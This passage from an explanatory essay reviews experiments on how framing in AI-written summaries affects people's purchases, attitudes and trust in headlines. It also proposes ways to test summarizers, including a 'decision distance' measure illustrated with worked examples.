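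Zhang and colleagues' combined sentence comes close to giving a model a bare list of facts before it decides. But their prompts are only a few sentences long, and the single framed fact in each is a probability. A test on longer documents could reuse the two accounts of the hospital that plans to close its emergency department at night, one about patients who will have to travel and one about the nurses it will hire. The model would decide whether a town council should object to the closure. It would make this decision from each account in five forms:

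- the original account
- a plain paraphrase that keeps the frame
- a neutralizing rewrite
- a list of the facts
- the original account, with a request to consider the opposite frame first

If the paraphrase reduces the difference between the two accounts as much as the neutralizing rewrite does, the neutralizing has contributed nothing.

Measuring consistency, accuracy and response to evidence would cover most of what can go wrong. Consistency is how little the frame changes the decision, after subtracting the variation between reruns. Accuracy is how often the model's decision matches the one informed people reach from the complete facts, which matters since a model can be consistent and wrong. Response to evidence is whether the decision changes when a relevant fact does. Zhang and colleagues measured only consistency, and Lyu and colleagues measured accuracy. Hwang and colleagues measured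 both, which is how they found that VAlign could improve one and damage the other. Bhalla and Gligorić measured consistency and, for one model, response to evidence.

For the last measurement, a fact swap could put the next emergency department only one mile away, which should make a council care much less about the closure. If the model objects just as often, the rewriter may have removed the distance along with the word "forced", or the model may have ignored the distance, and reading the rewrites would show which happened.

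## Experiments on people who read machine summaries

Framing in a summary matters much more if it changes people's decisions. The tests in which wording changed a model's decision don't show whether it changes people's. Several recent experiments have tested this by giving people a machine-written summary or rewrite and asking what they would buy, believe or support.

### Buying from a summary

After their audit of how often models change a text's tone, Alessa and colleagues tested whether such changes affect purchases. Seventy people read either reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or a model's summaries of those reviews. According to UC San Diego, the researchers chose examples with extreme changes of framing. In each, the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. Participants said they would buy the product in about 84% of cases after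 reading a summary and 52% after reading a review. They would also pay 4.5% more for the same product after reading a summary.

According to the published abstract, people were "32% more likely to purchase" after reading the summary. That figure is a difference in percentage points (84 − 52). In relative terms, they were about 62% more likely to buy (84/52 ≈ 1.62).

This effect is large, but the kind of summary that produced it is uncommon. In the audit, the four original models turned a neutral or negative review positive in only 3.9% of cases. If each of those summaries raised purchases by 32 points and the rest had no effect, the average increase would be about 1.2 points (0.039 × 32). The models more often removed a customer's enthusiasm, and the experiment didn't test whether that reduces sales.

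The result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two groups were equal in size, the reported chi-squared value of 78 implies about 660 choices, or nine to ten per person. A chi-squared test treats those choices as independent, which they aren't, but the difference would still be significant (p ≈ 0.004) even if each person counted only once.

It is less clear how much of the effect comes from framing, because no group read a summary that kept the review's tone. A short, tidy summary may make a product more appealing than a rambling complaint does, whatever the summary's tone. Participants also weren't making real purchases.

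### One page of search results, with and without a summary

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, separated the summary from its source more cleanly. They preregistered their hypotheses and showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. All pages on a topic had the same 12 results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Four-fifths of participants also saw a summary of about 100 words, at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written the summaries from the results, with instructions to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms.

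The summaries contained only information already on the page, so they are a good example of informational framing. The table gives the average difference from the group that saw no summary, on six-point scales. Cohen's *d* is that difference divided by the standard deviation.

| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 (*d* = 0.25) | −0.40 (*d* = 0.27) |
| Intention to use or consume | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.35 (*d* = 0.21) |
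| Policy views | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.34 (*d* = 0.23) |

(The policy questions asked about restrictions, so the researchers presumably reversed the scores.)

Xu and colleagues count all three hypotheses about the presence of a summary as supported, because their planned test combined the benefit and harm summaries. On their own, the benefit summaries changed attitudes but had no significant effect on intentions or policy views. The difference between the effects of benefit and harm summaries wasn't significant either, so the study doesn't establish that harm summaries are more persuasive. Placing a summary at the top instead of the middle had a small effect on attitudes and no detectable effect on intentions or policy views.

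People who read opposite summaries of the same results differed in attitude by 0.77 points, or about half a standard deviation. If the scores are roughly normal, a randomly chosen reader of the benefit summary would have a more favorable attitude than a randomly chosen reader of the opposite summary about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if framing had no effect.

Benefit summaries had more influence on the attitudes and intentions of people who were less familiar with the issue and of people who trusted AI more. Harm summaries had more influence on the intentions and policy views of people who trusted AI more, but familiarity with the issue made no significant difference. Participants rated their familiarity after seeing the page, so the summary may have affected those ratings.

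Some of the influence may be reasonable. When a search engine mentions only harms, a reader might infer that most of the evidence shows harm, much as a patient draws conclusions from which figure a doctor chooses to give. Here the inference would have been wrong, because the results were evenly divided.

The summaries were deliberately one-sided, so these figures are probably higher than an ordinary summary of the same page would produce. No group saw a balanced summary, and participants couldn't click on the results. They also answered immediately, so the experiment doesn't show how long the changes last.

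### Before or after the source

A reader who has both a summary and its source may be influenced by which comes first. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate four Amazon products, a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, at three points: after the seller's description, after either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and after the other one. The researchers made positive and negative versions of Amazon's own summaries by reversing each judgment, for example from "easy to use" to "difficult to use". They measured influence as

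influence = (rating after the text − rating before it) × *v*

where *v* is 1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one, so a positive result means that the reader moved in the text's direction. The table shows how far the summaries moved attitudes on a five-point scale, calculated from the researchers' regression for a reader with an average earlier rating.

| When participants read the summary | Positive summary | Negative summary |
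|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 0.30 | 1.48 |
| After the reviews | 0.16 | 0.62 |

Negative summaries influenced people much more than positive ones, perhaps partly because the seller's description had already made a good impression that was hard to improve. Summaries had at most about half as much influence when people had already read the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, reading the reviews changed people's attitudes in 77.5% of cases, compared with 53.8% for reading the summary.

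So a slanted summary does less damage if people go on to read the source. In this experiment, everyone saw the reviews, and there were only four. A shopper who reads only the summary has nothing to correct it. The rewritten summaries were also more extreme than Amazon's usual ones.

Participants seem to have underestimated the summaries' effect. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, although it had changed their ratings more than the reviews had in about 27%. One wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Helpfulness isn't quite the same as influence, but the gap is a reason not to rely on readers' own accounts of what influenced them.

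### Neutralized headlines

In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested whether removing framing undoes its effect on readers. They used ten opinion headlines and their subheadings from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel, choosing the ones that conservatives trusted least in a pretest. In their first study, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotional words with milder ones. In "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", for example, it changed "attack" to "criticism" and "license" to "permission".

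This had no detectable effect on the 176 Republicans who took part. On a seven-point scale, their trust in the headlines rose by 0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.17, which rules out all but a small benefit. Their sense that a headline told the whole story fell by 0.01, and their openness to its perspective rose by 0.04. They didn't find the new versions significantly less biased either.

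A separate group of conservatives, who saw both versions side by side, did rate the reworded ones less biased, at 59.4 against 63.1 out of 100. Apparently, people can notice a difference when comparing two versions even if it has no effect on those who read only one. Most human evaluations of neutralizing systems used comparisons, so they have this limitation. Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants, for instance, chose GPT-4's rewrites of Wikipedia passages as more neutral, but this doesn't show that someone who read only the rewrite would have judged its subject differently.

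In the second study, o3-mini could restructure whole sentences and was told to lower the emotional intensity and match "a conservative communication style". The Civil Rights Act headline now described Trump's action as "viewed as permitting discrimination". This version worked better, and among 176 conservatives, trust rose by 0.37 points and perceived bias fell by 0.34. The 172 liberals didn't react against the changes, and their trust rose by 0.16. Across both groups, openness to the article's perspective rose by 0.19.

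These gains are small, and the rewrites lost some fidelity. When other conservatives compared the rewritten headlines with the originals, they judged that a factual claim had changed 38.1% of the time, compared with 24.0% for the word replacements. The columnist had asserted that the policy permits discrimination, but the new headline attributes that view to nobody in particular. The rewrites also used the other side's style, so they may have gained trust by sounding more conservative rather than more neutral. A test on headlines from a conservative outlet would help to separate these explanations.

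Feroz and Kunst also had language models play the participants, giving each simulated participant a real person's demographic details and attitudes. In the first study, all six models predicted significant improvements on every measure, but the human readers showed none. In the second, o3-mini's simulated conservatives reported a fall in perceived bias of 0.96 points, almost three times the human figure, and three other models predicted a backlash among liberals that didn't happen. A developer who tests a neutralizing tool on simulated readers could therefore conclude that it works when it has no effect on people.

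### Opinions and discussions

A summary can change political opinions without stating anything false. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus*, in which 1,912 people read summaries of two historical events written by either Wikipedia's editors or GPT-4o. GPT-4o's ordinary summaries were accurate, but they led to more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's did. Summaries with a deliberately liberal frame also moved readers of every ideology to the left, while those with a conservative frame mainly moved conservatives to the right. One of the researchers thought that summaries of well-known events would probably have had no effect. Because the experiment used Wikipedia as its baseline, it shows that the two accounts differ in their effects but not which one is neutral.

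In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) showed 144 people simulated discussion threads with one of two kinds of summary. Summaries that described the arguments made polarized threads seem more balanced than they were, and readers changed their opinions less. Summaries that gave the percentages for and against made people conform to the majority more than reading the comments alone did. Opening with the count, as suggested for the town council with 90 comments for a plan and 10 against, may therefore make readers more likely to side with the majority. A council that wants independent judgments could show its members the arguments first and the count afterwards.

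In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) studied what people write after reading an AI summary. In two preregistered experiments, summaries improved the quality of comments without a systematic increase in toxicity. People also participated less in the discussions, and their comments became closer in meaning to the summary. Even a summary that favors no side can have this effect on what people write, because it suggests which parts of the subject are worth discussing.

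### Professional readers

The participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public making judgments with little at stake. In Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, Alessa says a change of framing could matter more in healthcare documents and in student profiles for school admissions. The three Swiss-trained lawyers in Cho and colleagues' study noticed which side a summary favored, but they were rating summaries rather than deciding cases.

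Expertise might protect professionals from framing. People who knew a lot about basketball were less affected by "made" and "missed", and familiarity weakened the effect of Xu and colleagues' benefit summaries. But familiarity didn't reliably weaken the effect of the harm summaries, and a caseworker who knows asylum law well still knows a new applicant only from the file. Alessa and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Choi and colleagues in which experts accepted language models' suggestions with little revision.

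Wang and colleagues' experiment with shoppers suggests that people are poor judges of whether a summary has influenced them, so the British caseworkers who told interviewers that summaries hadn't influenced their decisions may have been mistaken. The Home Office could check by having caseworkers decide closed cases again, some with the summary and some without. Since caseworkers must still read all the evidence, it could also test whether they should see the summary before or after the transcript.

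### Decisions as the measure

Alessa and colleagues object to altered summaries because readers may decide differently than they would have after the original text. This suggests a way to score a summarizer. A tester randomly assigns people to read the full source, a plain summary or a neutralized summary, then asks all of them for the same decision. If *p*ᵢ(*t*) is the share of people who say yes to case *i* after reading text *t*, the decision distance of a summary *S* is

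*d*ᵢ(*S*) = |*p*ᵢ(*S*) − *p*ᵢ(source)|

For the summaries in the purchase experiment, the distance between the overall averages was about 32 points. Comparing each product separately can give a different result, as these invented results for three headlamps show.

| Headlamp | Would buy after full reviews | After plain summary | After neutralized summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most customers love it | 90% | 85% | 65% |
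| Opinions are divided | 50% | 70% | 55% |
| Most customers dislike it | 10% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 50% | 60% | 55% |

The neutralized summaries make the good and bad headlamps sound alike, so their average distance from the full reviews is about 22 points per product, compared with 13 for the plain summaries. These errors cancel out in the overall average, which is 5 points from that of the full reviews for the neutralized summaries and 10 points for the plain ones.

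The tester also has to allow for chance. If half of all readers would say yes, two groups of 50 people who read the same text would still differ by about 8 percentage points on average. Having a second group read the full source shows how large this random difference is. A cheaper design would have each person decide from the summary, read the source and decide again, as Wang and colleagues did with reviews. This design could understate the distance, because the first impression may persist.

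The distance also depends on the choice of cases. If everyone would buy the headlamp whatever they read, even a badly slanted summary has a distance of zero. The tester should therefore include cases that divide informed people, because a frame is most likely to change the outcome there.

An advantage of this measure is that nobody has to decide which words count as loaded. It would also detect that a summary of the school-bus bid omitted the fires, provided the bid mentioned them. But if the supplier left them out, the full source is a poor standard. Suppose officials react to the bid as the model did in that example, so that 86% approve it as written, 80% approve a neutralized version, and 33% would approve if they knew about the fires. A summary that led 86% to approve would have a distance of zero, while the neutralized version would have a distance of 6 points, even though it brings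 officials slightly closer to the right decision.

Decision distance therefore measures fidelity in its effects on readers, not neutrality. The two conflict whenever the framing of a source affects decisions. Suppose that 70% of people who read the account of the hospital closure centered on patients want the council to object, compared with 40% of those who read the account centered on nurses. A frame-invariant summarizer gives both groups the same summary, so the same share, *p*, will object. Its two errors satisfy

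|*p* − 70| + |*p* − 40| ≥ 30

and must average at least 15 points, however good the summarizer is. A frame-preserving summarizer could have no error on either account, but it would leave the 30-point gap between their readers intact.

Testing a neutralizing summarizer requires another group of readers, who read both accounts or a checked list of the facts and have time to discuss them. If 55% of this group want the council to object, a summary that produces the same share has no error when measured against the group, but an error of 15 points when measured against either source. Even this group's answer depends on who chose the facts and the order in which people read them, and its members may disagree for good reasons. The group's answer is a more suitable standard for a council that wants to make a sound decision, while distance from the source is more suitable for one that wants to know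 what it would have decided after reading a particular writer's account.
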